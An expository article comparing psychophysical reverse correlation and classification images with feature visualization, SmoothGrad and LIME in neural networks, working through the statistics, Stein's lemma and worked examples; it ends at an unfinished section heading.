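# Psychophysical reverse correlation and the validity of feature visualization in neural networks

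## What are reverse correlation and feature visualization, and why compare them?

Reverse correlation is a family of methods for inferring what drives an observer's responses. The researcher varies a stimulus at random, records the responses and works out which variations went with which response. Researchers use feature visualization, another family of methods, to study a similar question in artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind modern image recognition. They try to find what a particular part of the network responds to. Both kinds of method usually produce a picture.

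*Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) describes a 1996 reverse-correlation experiment on vernier acuity, the ability to see that two line segments are slightly out of alignment. Ahumada, who was also the observer, viewed two side-by-side lines on a screen and judged whether the right one was level with the left or one pixel higher. New random visual noise covered the display on every trial, which caused many mistakes. After 1,600 trials, Ahumada sorted the noise fields into four groups, according to which display had appeared and which answer had followed, and averaged each group pixel by pixel. Adding the two averages for one answer and subtracting the two for the other produced a single image that contained a pattern, even though every noise field was random.

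The pattern comes from the pixels that influence the observer's answer. On each trial, the noise randomly brightens some pixels and darkens others. If a pixel doesn't affect the answer, it is as likely to be bright as dark whichever answer the observer gives, so its average approaches zero over many trials. If brightening a pixel makes the observer more likely to answer "higher", that pixel is bright more often than dark in trials with that answer, and its average over those trials stays above zero.

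An ideal observer in this task would use only the right-hand side of the display, since nothing on the left ever changes. Ahumada's image had weights on both sides. According to Ahumada, the observer was probably unsure exactly where the lines were on the screen and so had to compare one with the other. Counting right and wrong answers would not have revealed that the observer used the left side.

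### Reverse correlation: terms and early history

An *observer*, in this vocabulary, is any system that takes a stimulus and gives a response: a person, a neuron, a network or one part of a network. The noise that the experimenter adds is *external noise*. Observers also have *internal noise*, random variation arising inside them, which is why a person may give different answers to the same noisy image on two occasions. The standard model is the *linear observer*. It multiplies each pixel of the stimulus by a weight, adds up the products, adds internal noise and compares the total with a criterion. With g for the stimulus, w for the weights, ε for the internal noise and b for the criterion, the answer is "yes" when

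w · g + ε > b.

The weights w are the observer's *template*. The *classification image*, the average noise on trials with one response minus the average noise on trials with the other, is an estimate of the template. For a linear observer and suitable noise, this estimate is provably correct up to a scale factor.

The noise has to be strong enough to mislead the observer on a fair number of trials, but weak enough that the observer does not resort to guessing. Many experimenters therefore adjust the signal's strength during the experiment to keep performance near 75% correct.

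Psychophysical reverse correlation began in hearing research. In 1965 Ahumada, then a graduate student, tape-recorded the sounds from a standard experiment in which listeners report whether a faint tone is present in noise, hoping to find what had prompted each answer. This first attempt failed because the tones were too faint to show up in the digitized tapes. A second design succeeded by using a narrower band of noise and playing the same tape to the listener repeatedly, to average out the listener's internal noise. Ahumada's 1967 thesis reported that the listener's ratings followed the energy in a very narrow band of frequencies around the tone when it was present, but in a wider band when it was absent, a difference that no single linear filter could produce.

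Ahumada and Lovell (1971) replaced the tape with computer-generated sounds whose every frequency component they knew, and related the listeners' ratings to the energy of each component. The listeners had to detect a 500-hertz tone, according to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* (Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2013). The weights again differed between trials with and without the tone. Some were negative, so energy at those frequencies counted against hearing a tone. The results fitted a model that combines several linear channels nonlinearly, so the first auditory classification images already contradicted the simple linear model that makes such images easiest to interpret.

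Physiologists use a similar procedure to study single neurons. They present a random stimulus, record when the neuron fires (its spikes), and average the stretches of stimulus that came just before each spike. This *spike-triggered average* is the counterpart of a classification image, with a spike in place of a "yes". Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, traces classification images and related methods to established statistical frameworks that became common tools in the study of biological systems. Techniques still pass between the two fields. For example, Varnet and colleagues estimate a listener's template with smoothed regression, which has long been used to study the receptive fields of single neurons.

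Social psychologists later adopted the method, mostly for faces. *Visualising mental representations* (2017), a primer for that field, describes the usual design. The researcher lays random noise over a fixed base image, typically an average of many faces, and the participant picks which of two noisy versions looks more, for example, trustworthy or dominant. After about 300 to 1,000 choices, the researcher averages the chosen noise patterns. Averaging leaves very small values, so the researcher amplifies them until the pattern is visible, then lays it over the base face. If the participant's choices carried little signal, this step also amplifies leftover noise.

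The method is called "reverse" because the participant decides what the signal is, whereas the experimenter decides in an ordinary detection experiment. Much of its appeal is that participants may do this without being able to describe the signal. A 2008 Dutch study, which the primer uses as its example, had participants choose which of two faces looked more Moroccan. If a participant associates Moroccans with crime, the averaged face should look more criminal, even though nobody in the experiment has mentioned crime.

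### How a network yields a picture

An image-classifying neural network takes in the brightness and colour of every pixel and outputs a score for each category on a list, such as "candle" or "school bus". It computes these scores through layers of *units*. A basic unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. Researchers also use "unit" for a channel, which applies one set of weights at every position in the image, and sometimes for a direction, which is a particular combination of neurons.

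A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps, over many example images, until the network performs its task well. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance what a given unit will respond to. In the first layer, each weight belongs to a pixel, so we can display a unit's weights as an image, which often shows an edge or a stroke. In later layers, the weights belong to the activations of other units, and we learn very little by displaying them.

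One way around the problem is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most strongly, called its *natural exemplars*. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. They add that the collection may lack the most informative images.

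Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to build the image instead. They called the method *activation maximization*. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. The task is to find the x, among images of a fixed overall contrast, for which a(x) is largest. The weights stay as they are, and only the image changes. The procedure starts from random pixels and then repeats one step:

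x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

The derivative ∂a(x)/∂x shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, and η sets the size of the step. Each step changes all the pixels at once in the direction that raises the activation fastest. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to keep its contrast constant, and ended the process when the activation had nearly stopped rising. The method finds a local maximum, so a higher one may exist elsewhere.

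Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small networks they had trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on patches of natural images (12 by 12). They started from nine different random images for each unit, and to their surprise most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels the runs no longer agreed, and they doubted that one simple picture could represent a higher-layer unit as images grew larger.

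Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, later applied the idea to GoogLeNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs. Plain activation maximization produced images full of fine, meaningless texture that nevertheless activated the units strongly. To get recognizable pictures, they ran 2,560 steps per image, shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at random before each step, and changed the mathematical description of the image so that fine texture built up more slowly. Constraints or penalties that keep the synthesized image smooth or natural-looking are called *image priors*. The resulting images, with their fur, eyes and curves, made the method well known. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the 2009 procedure almost unchanged, although Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found its simple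 form insufficient for networks trained on medical images.

An *attribution map* shows how much each part of a particular input, such as a photograph that the network has labelled "dog", contributed to the label. A simple version uses the same derivatives as activation maximization, but computes them only once, at the photograph, and displays them as an image. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would most alter the score for that label. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) distinguish attribution, which concerns the response to an individual sample, from feature visualization, which concerns a unit's general sensitivity. Some older papers call attribution "feature visualization".

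### Two similar claims

The primer on faces describes classification images as "visual proxies of mental representations", and Varnet and colleagues write of the listener's "internal decision template". According to Olah and colleagues, feature visualization is meant to show "what a network — or parts of a network — are looking for". Erhan and colleagues more cautiously hoped for "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". All of these works qualify their claims. The primer says that the proper interpretation of its images is unclear, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that feature visualization will never suffice by itself.

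"Looking for" is shorthand for a claim about a unit's activations, and the claim could be either of two things. It could be that this image activates the unit strongly, which is true by construction because the procedure searched for such an image. Or it could be that images resembling this one activate the unit and other images do not. Most viewers will take the picture to mean the second, but the search doesn't guarantee it. "Mental representation" has the same ambiguity. The criminal-looking face is, by arithmetic, the average of the noise patterns the participant chose, but it takes further evidence to show that such a face guides the participant's judgements of people.

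Both methods reduce a system with an enormous number of possible inputs to one picture, which viewers may be tempted to treat as an account of the system. Psychophysicists have had since the 1970s to learn when that is a mistake. Murray's review lists statistical tests, better-weighted averages and methods for detecting nonlinear behaviour among the developments of the fifteen years before 2011. Little of this seems to have reached the people who first made pictures of units. Neither the 2009 report nor the 2017 article cites any work on classification images. Erhan and colleagues liken their work to the study of single neurons, and Nguyen and colleagues trace the idea to the physiologists Hubel and Wiesel, who in the 1950s found a cell in a cat's visual cortex that fired for bars of light at a certain angle.

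Reverse correlation and feature visualization are worth comparing, despite their different procedures, because both face the difficulty of representing a complicated system by a single image. A classification image averages responses to many random disturbances, while activation maximization follows a gradient toward a maximum. A person tires after a few thousand trials and answers inconsistently, whereas a network with fixed weights will normally respond the same way to the same image every time. These differences remove some of the difficulties psychophysicists face, most importantly the shortage of trials.

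### What makes a picture valid

A picture of an observer is *valid* if it lets us predict the observer's responses to new stimuli of the kind that matter. Geirhos and colleagues use a similar test, which they doubt feature visualizations pass. They hold that someone who understands a unit should be able to predict something about its activation for a new image. In the weakest version they consider, that person need only predict whether the activation will be closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum.

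Predicting the response to a new image from either kind of picture requires a rule. For a classification image, the rule is to multiply the estimated template by the new image, sum the result, and compare the sum with the criterion. A feature visualization doesn't come with a rule, so in practice a person judges what the picture shows and whether the new image resembles it.

The stimuli used to test a template must also be new. Varnet and colleagues had three listeners each judge 10,000 noisy recordings of "aba" or "ada", and described each sound by its energy in 1,380 small blocks of time and frequency. With so many weights to estimate, a model can fit chance features of the noise a listener heard and then fail to predict the listener's judgments of new recordings, so they required their templates to predict data not used in the fitting.

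Which stimuli matter depends on what the picture is used for. For the "aba" and "ada" listeners, they might be other recordings in equally heavy noise, or ordinary speech. Varnet and colleagues assumed that the noise level does not change how people tell the two sounds apart. If it does, a template could be valid for the laboratory but misleading about conversation. For a unit in an image classifier, the stimuli of interest are usually photographs.

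By this standard, some familiar signs of quality are weak evidence. The agreement among Erhan and colleagues' nine runs shows that the search is repeatable. They also fed each finished pattern back into the network and found that it usually activated its own unit more than the others. This is better evidence, but it still concerns only synthetic patterns. How easily people can recognize a picture also matters little.

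Olah and colleagues give a small example of the test that is needed. Their first image for one unit in GoogLeNet showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images and forced them to differ, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they changed the prediction to dog fur. They then checked the photographs that activated the unit and found that the new prediction was broadly right, though one photograph was of a spoon.

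## When does averaging noise recover an observer's template?

For a linear observer, averaging recovers the template if the noise is Gaussian and white. "White" means the experimenter draws each pixel's noise independently, and "Gaussian" means the values follow a bell curve. The proof is short, and we can also use it to work out practical details such as how many trials an experiment needs.

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, apply the linear observer to a task in which the observer sees one of two signals, X or Y, and reports which it was. The total that the observer compares with the criterion, called the decision variable, is

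s = T · (signal + N) + Z

where T is the template, N the external noise and Z the internal noise. The answer is "X" if s reaches the criterion. Let N_XY stand for the average noise field over the trials on which the signal was X and the answer was "Y", and similarly for the other three classes of trial. The classification image is then

C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY),

which is the sum that Ahumada used for the vernier lines. Its expected value, meaning the average over many imagined repetitions of the whole experiment, is

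E[C] = kT

with k a positive number.

### Why the average points along the template

A noise field is a list of numbers, one per pixel, so we can treat it as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as there are pixels. The template is another arrow in the same space. Any noise field splits into a part that lies along the template and a part at right angles to it:

N = (T · N / |T|²) T + N⊥

Here |T| is the length of the template. The part of the noise at right angles to the template, N⊥, can't influence the answer because it adds nothing to the weighted sum (T · N⊥ = 0). In Gaussian white noise, N⊥ is also statistically independent of the part along the template. N⊥ is therefore independent of the answer, and its expected average is zero in all four classes of trial. So each of the four averages is a multiple of T, apart from chance error.

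High values of T · N make the answer "X" more likely, so the two averages for "X" are positive multiples of T and the two for "Y" are negative multiples. Subtracting the "Y" averages from the "X" averages leaves a positive multiple of T.

We can also calculate its size if the internal noise is Gaussian. Let σ be the standard deviation of the external noise at each pixel and σ_Z that of the internal noise. For a given signal, the decision variable has variance V = σ²|T|² + σ_Z². Suppose the observer answers "X" to that signal with probability p, and let φ(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off a proportion p of its area. The average noise for the answer "X" minus the average noise for the answer "Y" then has the expected value

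σ² φ(z) / (p(1 − p)√V) × T

and k is the sum of the two factors in front of T, one for each signal.

The argument needs Gaussian white noise to make N⊥ independent. If neighbouring pixels are correlated, the experimenter has to correct for this by multiplying each noise field by the inverse of the noise's covariance before averaging, as in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* (2014). The same paper calls the linear template a "strong" assumption and warns that the resulting image may be distorted where that assumption fails.

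### From two pixels to 4,096

Take a display of two pixels that never contains a signal, and an observer with the template T = (2, 1) who answers "yes" half the time. There is only one kind of stimulus, so the formula shrinks to the average noise for "yes" minus the average noise for "no". With p = ½, φ(z) is about 0.399 and φ(z)/(p(1 − p)) is about 1.596. If the observer has no internal noise, √V is σ√5, and the expected difference image is

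(1.596 / √5) σ × (2, 1) ≈ (1.43, 0.71)σ.

If the observer also has internal noise, with as much variance as the external noise contributes to the weighted sum, √V rises to σ√10 and the expected image shrinks to about (1.01, 0.50)σ. The internal noise determines the answer on some trials, and including the noise fields from those trials shrinks both pixels of each average by the same factor. The first pixel therefore still has twice the weight of the second, as in the template, but the experimenter needs twice as many trials to get an equally clear image.

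A template is much harder to recover with images of a realistic size. Suppose the display has 64 by 64 pixels and the observer, free of internal noise, weights all 4,096 equally. The difference image has the same total length as before, about 1.6σ, but spread over all the pixels, this leaves only about 0.025σ for each. After 10,000 trials, split evenly between the two answers, the standard error of each pixel is σ√(2/5,000), or 0.02σ, so a pixel that the observer uses will barely stand out from chance variation. With internal noise as strong as in the two-pixel example, the expected value drops to 0.018σ, which is less than the standard error. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of trials, raising the expected value to five standard errors would take about 160,000 trials without internal noise and 320,000 with it.

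A template is easier to recover when the observer relies on a small part of the display. If the observer uses only 100 of the 4,096 pixels, each has an expected value of 0.16σ, or eight standard errors after 10,000 trials. A blank region in a classification image may therefore be one that the observer ignored, or one where the observer spread weight too thinly across many pixels for the experiment to detect.

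Experimenters can manage with fewer trials per observer by pooling observers' data and blurring the result. In *Pattern recognition in correlated and uncorrelated noise*, Conrey and Gold (2009) used images of 200 by 200 pixels. They combined three observers' data, 30,000 trials for each kind of noise, and blurred the resulting images over neighbourhoods of 9 by 9 pixels to make the structure easier to see. A plain average over 81 neighbouring pixels would cut the random error to a ninth, but it would also remove any detail finer than the neighbourhood.

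The noise can also have fewer independent values. In McIlhagga's *Classification images for contrast discrimination* (2021), observers saw two patterns of horizontal light and dark bars and chose the one with the higher contrast. The noise took a single value along each horizontal line, which left only about 150 weights to estimate, and 1,800 trials per observer at each contrast were enough to produce usable templates.

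### Biased observers

People often favour one answer over the other. For a linear observer, this bias doesn't change the shape of the recovered template, because each of the four averages is a multiple of T wherever the criterion lies. It does make some averages more reliable than others. If an observer rarely answers "Y", it takes unusual noise to produce that answer, so the average noise for "Y" is a large multiple of T. But that average comes from few trials, so its random error is also large.

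The classic formula weights all four averages equally despite these differences. According to Lu and Liu, in *Computing dynamic classification images from correlation maps* (2006), Ahumada offered this formula as a heuristic, and Murray, Bennett and Sekuler derived the best weights in 2002, assuming a linear observer with Gaussian internal noise. They multiply each average by its φ(z) before combining the four. This follows from the sizes above, because the best weight for a noisy measurement is proportional to its expected size divided by its variance. When both signals appear equally often, an average's expected size is proportional to φ(z)/p, where p is now the probability of that average's answer. Its variance is proportional to 1/p, so p cancels and leaves φ(z).

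An observer who answers "X" on 90% of the trials with signal X and 40% of the trials with signal Y is right 75% of the time. For this observer, the averages from X trials get a weight of about 0.18 and those from Y trials about 0.39, because answers to Y are more evenly divided and carry more information about the effect of the noise. Equal weights would require about 16% more trials for the same precision. That is a modest difference for a fairly strong bias, and the two formulas are identical for an unbiased observer.

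Lu and Liu found a case where neither the equal-weight nor the optimal-weight formula produced a discernible image. Their three observers each watched 10,000 noisy films of moving dots that depicted a person walking forward or backward, and all three favoured the answer "forward". A plain correlation between the noise at each pixel and the answer produced images that clearly showed the dots of both walkers.

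This is surprising, because the correlation amounts to ignoring which film was shown and comparing all the "forward" answers with all the "backward" ones. Pooling the trials this way should require a third more trials than the four-class formula for an unbiased linear observer who is right 75% of the time. Lu and Liu conjecture that people process biological motion nonlinearly, or that their internal noise isn't of the assumed kind, but say they can't yet characterize either.

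Pooling also removes a safeguard against traces of the signal in the recorded noise fields. The four-class formula compares the two answers to the same signal, so the subtraction removes any such trace. With pooled trials the trace remains, because most "forward" answers come from forward films, and it would look like a picture of the walkers. A clear correlation map from pooled trials is good evidence of a template only if the experimenter has ruled out such a trace.

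### Fitting the template instead of averaging

Another approach is to treat the problem as one of prediction and search for the weights that best account for the recorded answers. Varnet and colleagues credit Knoblauch and Maloney with this "major advance". They used a generalized linear model, in which the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of the stimulus through a fixed S-shaped function. In McIlhagga's version, g_x is the difference in contrast between the two patterns at height x, and

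d = Σ w_x g_x

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The observer is still linear. The S-shaped curve comes from the internal noise, which McIlhagga assumes follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve. A computer program finds the weights w_x that make the observer's actual answers most probable. This procedure doesn't depend on N⊥ averaging to zero, so the stimulus noise need not be Gaussian, as Varnet and colleagues point out.

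Regression also lets the researcher choose what counts as the stimulus. In *How musical expertise shapes speech perception* (2015), listeners had to tell "da" from "ga" in noise. An earlier version of the analysis had entered the noise and the spoken target as separate terms, which assumes that the two simply add up. The 2015 study first passed each sound through a simulation of the inner ear. Because that simulation isn't linear, the two no longer simply add up, so the study entered the simulated response to the whole noisy recording.

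The greatest practical benefit is that the researcher can build in an expectation that neighbouring weights will be similar. McIlhagga's first templates were very noisy, and the remedy was to subtract a penalty from the quantity being maximized:

λ Σ (w_(x−1) − 2w_x + w_(x+1))²

The term in brackets is zero when three neighbouring weights lie on a straight line and grows as the middle one departs from it. McIlhagga chose λ, the strength of the penalty, by five-fold cross-validation. For each candidate λ, the program fits the weights to four-fifths of the trials, measures how well they predict the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been left out once. It then selects the λ that gave the best predictions.

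Varnet and colleagues say that exploiting such dependencies between neighbours can significantly reduce the number of trials needed. But this gain depends on assuming that the observer's weights vary smoothly. A smoothed template looks smooth whether or not the weights are, so its smoothness isn't evidence about them. Cross-validation offers some protection, since a penalty that erases important detail will make predictions worse, but in a short experiment the difference may be too small to notice.

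### Measuring internal noise

According to Murray and Gold, a classification image completely characterizes a linear observer except for the power of its internal noise. To measure that power, experimenters present each stimulus twice, with the same noise field, and count how often the observer's two answers agree.

For an unbiased linear observer with Gaussian internal noise and no signal, the expected agreement is

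½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the share of the decision variable's variance that comes from the external noise. An observer without internal noise agrees with their own earlier answer every time, and one who guesses agrees half the time. When internal and external noise contribute equally, as in the two-pixel example, the figure is two-thirds.

Conrey and Gold ran such a test in sessions of 1,500 trials. The second 750 trials repeated the first 750 in the same order, with the same signals, contrasts and noise. They distinguish internal noise of constant strength from internal noise that grows with the contrast of the stimulus, and say earlier experiments often found the second kind to be about as powerful as the external noise. An experimenter could make constant internal noise negligible by strengthening the external noise, but this doesn't work when the internal noise grows along with it.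 The loss of clarity in the two-pixel example is therefore close to what we should expect from people.

### Testing a template against behaviour

The averages will produce some image for any observer, linear or not, so researchers check whether it predicts performance. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2005), in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, proved that a linear observer's efficiency can be recovered from the classification image. Efficiency compares an observer with the ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the noisy stimulus. If we measure it as the square of the observer's sensitivity divided by the square of the ideal observer's, then for a linear observer in white noise

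efficiency = cos²θ × σ²|T|² / (σ²|T|² + σ_Z²).

Here θ is the angle between the observer's template and the ideal template. The ideal template for telling X from Y is the difference between the two signals. If the signal in the two-pixel example brightens only the first pixel, the ideal template is (1, 0). An observer with T = (2, 1) then has an efficiency of 80% without internal noise and 40% when internal and external noise are equal.

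The classification image reflects both sources of inefficiency. A poor template points away from the ideal one, and internal noise makes the whole image smaller. With D for the difference between the two signals, and K for the sum of φ(z)/(p(1 − p)) over both of them, the predicted efficiency is

(C · D)² / (σ² K² |D|²).

This formula uses only the classification image, the stimuli and the proportions of each answer. It needs far fewer trials than a readable picture does because it combines all the pixels into one number. In the 4,096-pixel example, if the ideal template is also uniform, the classification image's component along it has an expected length of 1.6σ and a standard error of 0.02σ.

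Conrey and Gold applied the test to two tasks, judging which way a blurred patch of stripes was tilted and telling a cube from a pyramid with its top cut off. In white noise, observers were only slightly more efficient than their classification images predicted. When the noise consisted mainly of coarse, gradual variations, observers in the stripes task were several orders of magnitude more efficient than predicted, so the linear template must have missed most of what they were doing.

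The good result in white noise didn't establish that the observers were linear there. A linear observer's four averages would all have the same shape, apart from sign. But when observers reported the wrong tilt in white noise, the average noise showed a negative image of the stripes on the screen and no positive image of the stripes they reported. Conrey and Gold take such differences as strong evidence that the observers were uncertain about some property of the signal, such as its exact position. An observer can therefore come close to passing the efficiency test without fitting the model it assumes, so comparing the four averages is a useful second check.

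Predicting individual answers is harder than predicting overall efficiency. McIlhagga tested three observers at four levels of contrast, and in all twelve cases the template predicted the left-out answers significantly better than a null model that gave every trial the same chance of a correct answer. The improvement was small in absolute terms. For one observer, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the answer given rose from 54% under the null model to 56% under the template at the lowest contrast, and from 55% to 60% at the highest.

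Even this result may overstate how well the templates predict the observers' answers. The null model ignored trial-to-trial variation in the difference in contrast between the two patterns, so some of the improvement could come simply from accounting for which trials were easy. McIlhagga calls the null model a "straw man". At the two highest contrasts, a model that transformed the contrasts nonlinearly before applying the template predicted all three observers' answers even better.

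Internal noise limits how accurate such predictions can be. In the two-pixel example with equal internal and external noise, even the exact template would predict only 75% of the answers. A template that predicts 70% of this observer's answers is therefore close to the best possible, but 70% for an observer with little internal noise would mean the template had missed a lot. Researchers need the repeated presentations to tell these cases apart.

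All of these tests use stimuli much like those that produced the template. *Estimating predictive stimulus features from psychophysical data* (2010) applies logistic regression to judgements of faces. It treats the template as a direction in the space of possible stimuli and proposes using it to generate optimized stimuli for further experiments. If the template is right, altering a face in that direction should change the observer's answers more than an equally large alteration in any other direction. An experimenter can test this by showing people both kinds of altered face.

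## How are feature visualizations and attribution maps related to classification images?

For a linear observer, the template is the direction in which a small change to the stimulus alters the response most. For a unit in a network, that direction is the gradient, the list of the response's derivatives with respect to each pixel. Activation maximization follows the gradient step by step, and the simplest attribution maps display it. Reverse correlation uses only the unit's responses to estimate the average gradient over a region of images. This works for nonlinear units too, provided the noise is Gaussian.

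### From averaged noise to an averaged gradient

Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an image x, and add Gaussian white noise e with variance σ² at each pixel. An experimenter who multiplies each noise field by the activation it produced, and averages the products over many trials, obtains an estimate of E[f(x + e) e]. According to Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables,

E[f(x + e) e] / σ² = E[∇f(x + e)]

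where ∇f is the gradient. To measure the left side, we need only the unit's responses. To compute the right side, we need the gradient at each noisy image.

The proof is short for a single pixel. The bell curve p(e) has the slope p′(e) = −e p(e)/σ², so

∫ f(x + e) e p(e) de / σ² = −∫ f(x + e) p′(e) de = ∫ f′(x + e) p(e) de.

The last step is integration by parts. The boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian density falls to zero much faster than any realistic activation grows. The pixels in white noise are independent, so the same argument applies to each pixel separately.

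Physiologists have long relied on this identity. *Intrinsic gain modulation and adaptive neural coding* (2008) uses the same integration by parts to relate a neuron's spike-triggered average to the gradient of its firing probability. *Features and dimensions*, a study of how flies estimate motion, calls a version of it the "key step" in its analysis of the stimuli that precede a spike.

The lemma requires a response without jumps. An observer who answers "yes" or "no" and has no internal noise violates this condition, since the answer is constant on either side of the criterion and its gradient there is zero. Reverse correlation still works for such an observer. The left side of the identity then equals the gradient of the smoothed response E[f(x + e)], which exists even when f jumps. If the observer does have internal noise, the probability of a "yes" usually changes smoothly with the stimulus,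 and we can apply the lemma to that probability. With p for the overall proportion of "yes" answers, the average noise for "yes" minus the average noise for "no" has the expected value

σ² / (p(1 − p)) × E[∇P(yes | x + e)].

For a linear observer with Gaussian internal noise, the averaged gradient is φ(z)/√V times the template, which matches the formula for the linear observer's difference image. In an experiment with two signals, the noise is centred on each signal, so the classification image is the sum of two average gradients, one from the neighbourhood of each signal.

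### SmoothGrad and LIME

The right side of Stein's identity is also the formula for a popular kind of attribution map. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tried to improve plain gradient maps, which tend to look like scattered dots that only roughly follow the object in the photograph. They suspected that the derivatives fluctuate too sharply to be informative at a single point. To test this, they moved gradually from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that a person couldn't tell from the original. The network labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel changed substantially.

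Smilkov and colleagues addressed this by adding Gaussian noise to the photograph many times, computing a gradient map for each noisy copy and averaging the maps. By Stein's lemma, reverse correlation around the same photograph, with the same noise, would converge to the same picture. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies and preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, judging by eye because they had no true map to compare with. For photographs, they also displayed the absolute values of the gradients, which looked clearer. Unlike a classification image, such a map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

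Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some noisy copies contain pixels darker than black or brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, and puts their share at up to 12.6%. Monitors can't display such pixels, so vision scientists have to cut the noise off at the ends of the range, and it is no longer exactly Gaussian. A network accepts any numbers, but the average then includes its behaviour on images that cannot exist.

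LIME, a method from 2016, works from the network's outputs and needs no gradients. For a photograph, it typically hides random sets of patches, records the network's score for each altered version, and fits a weight to each patch so that the weighted sum predicts the scores. The fitted weights are the explanation. Hiding patches brings difficulties of its own, but the fitting works equally well with noise. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear function by least squares. They proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same explanation as the number of noisy copies grows:

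Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

Here a is the noisy input and Σ is the covariance of the noise. For white noise, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ is the same as dividing by σ², which gives the left side of Stein's identity. Both methods are therefore reverse correlation around a single input. They match the method used in physiology exactly. Borji and Lin (2019) point out in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* that a spike-triggered average corrected for stimulus correlations is equivalent to a least-squares regression of the responses on the stimulus.

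In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, about 100 noisy copies were enough to make the two explanations nearly coincide. But those networks had only 2, 11 or 15 inputs, and C-LIME requires much more computation with images. Consider a linear unit that weights all 4,096 pixels of an image equally. A single gradient gives every weight exactly. A least-squares fit needs the responses to 4,097 noisy images, one for each weight and one for the constant. Averaging noise times response needs about 102,000 images before each weight is five standard errors above zero, even after the experimenter subtracts the mean response. With yes/no answers, it needs the 160,000 trials mentioned earlier.

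Computing gradients takes fewer runs of the network than correlating noise with responses, because a gradient contains a number for every pixel, while a response is only one number. A researcher who can compute gradients therefore has little reason to use the noise method, unless the response changes abruptly, as a network's final choice of label does.

### Average slope and peak

Activation maximization uses the same gradients to change an image step by step, and it displays the final image rather than the gradients. If we started many runs from grey images with added Gaussian noise and averaged only their first steps, we would get the reverse-correlation image around grey. The procedures differ from the second step on, because activation maximization takes each new gradient at the image produced by the previous step.

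A classification image is the average slope of the response over a region of images that the experimenter chose, while a feature visualization is an image at which the response peaks. The gradient is zero at an unconstrained peak, so a gradient map of a finished feature visualization could be blank.

A unit with two pixels shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose it responds most strongly to the image (4, 1), and its activation falls off along a bell curve with distance from that image, equally in every direction. A successful search returns (4, 1) wherever it starts. Reverse correlation returns a multiple of the difference between (4, 1) and the image at the centre of the noise:

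| Centre of the noise | Direction of the average slope |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| (4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (4, 1) | none: the average slope is zero |

Around (4, 0), the experimenter would conclude that the unit uses only the second pixel. That is true for small changes to that image, where the first pixel is already at its best value, but not for the unit in general. Activation maximization avoids this error, but the peak alone doesn't show how quickly the activation falls off around it or whether the unit has other peaks. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no feature visualization can be reliable for a network about which nothing else is known.

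### One linear unit, several pictures

We might expect the disagreement to disappear for a linear unit, since its slope is the same everywhere. It does disappear under one constraint, but not under others. Take a unit with three pixels and the weights (3, 1, −2), so that

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃.

Reverse correlation with white noise returns a multiple of (3, 1, −2) for any base image and noise level. For a linear unit whose exact activation we can record, the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, as long as it is independent across pixels and has the same variance in each.

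Activation maximization has no answer at all without a constraint, because the activation keeps rising as the first pixel gets brighter. Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall contrast. If we fix the length of the image at 1, the search returns the weights divided by their own length, √14:

(0.80, 0.27, −0.53)

This points in the same direction as the template. But a picture also has to fit between black and white. If each pixel can only take values from 0 to 1, the activation is highest at

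(1, 1, 0).

The search made every pixel with a positive weight white and every pixel with a negative weight black. The image shows only the signs of the weights, so a unit with the weights (0.1, 5, −0.01) would produce the same image. If the sum of the pixels' absolute values can't exceed 1 instead, the best image for the original unit is (1, 0, 0), which shows only which weight is largest.

The result also depends on when the search stops. Suppose the search starts from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a step size of 0.05 and pixel values limited to the range from 0 to 1. After three steps the image is (0.95, 0.65, 0.20), and its differences from grey are still in the same ratio as the weights, 3 : 1 : −2. After ten steps it has reached the corner (1, 1, 0). The three-step image represents the weights more accurately, although it activates the unit less (3.1 against 4).

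Each of these pictures correctly solves its own maximization problem. But a viewer who sees only (1, 1, 0) will probably conclude that the first two pixels matter equally, when one has three times the weight of the other. The viewer has to know the constraint to read even a linear unit's picture correctly.

### Weights that extract a signal and the pattern it makes

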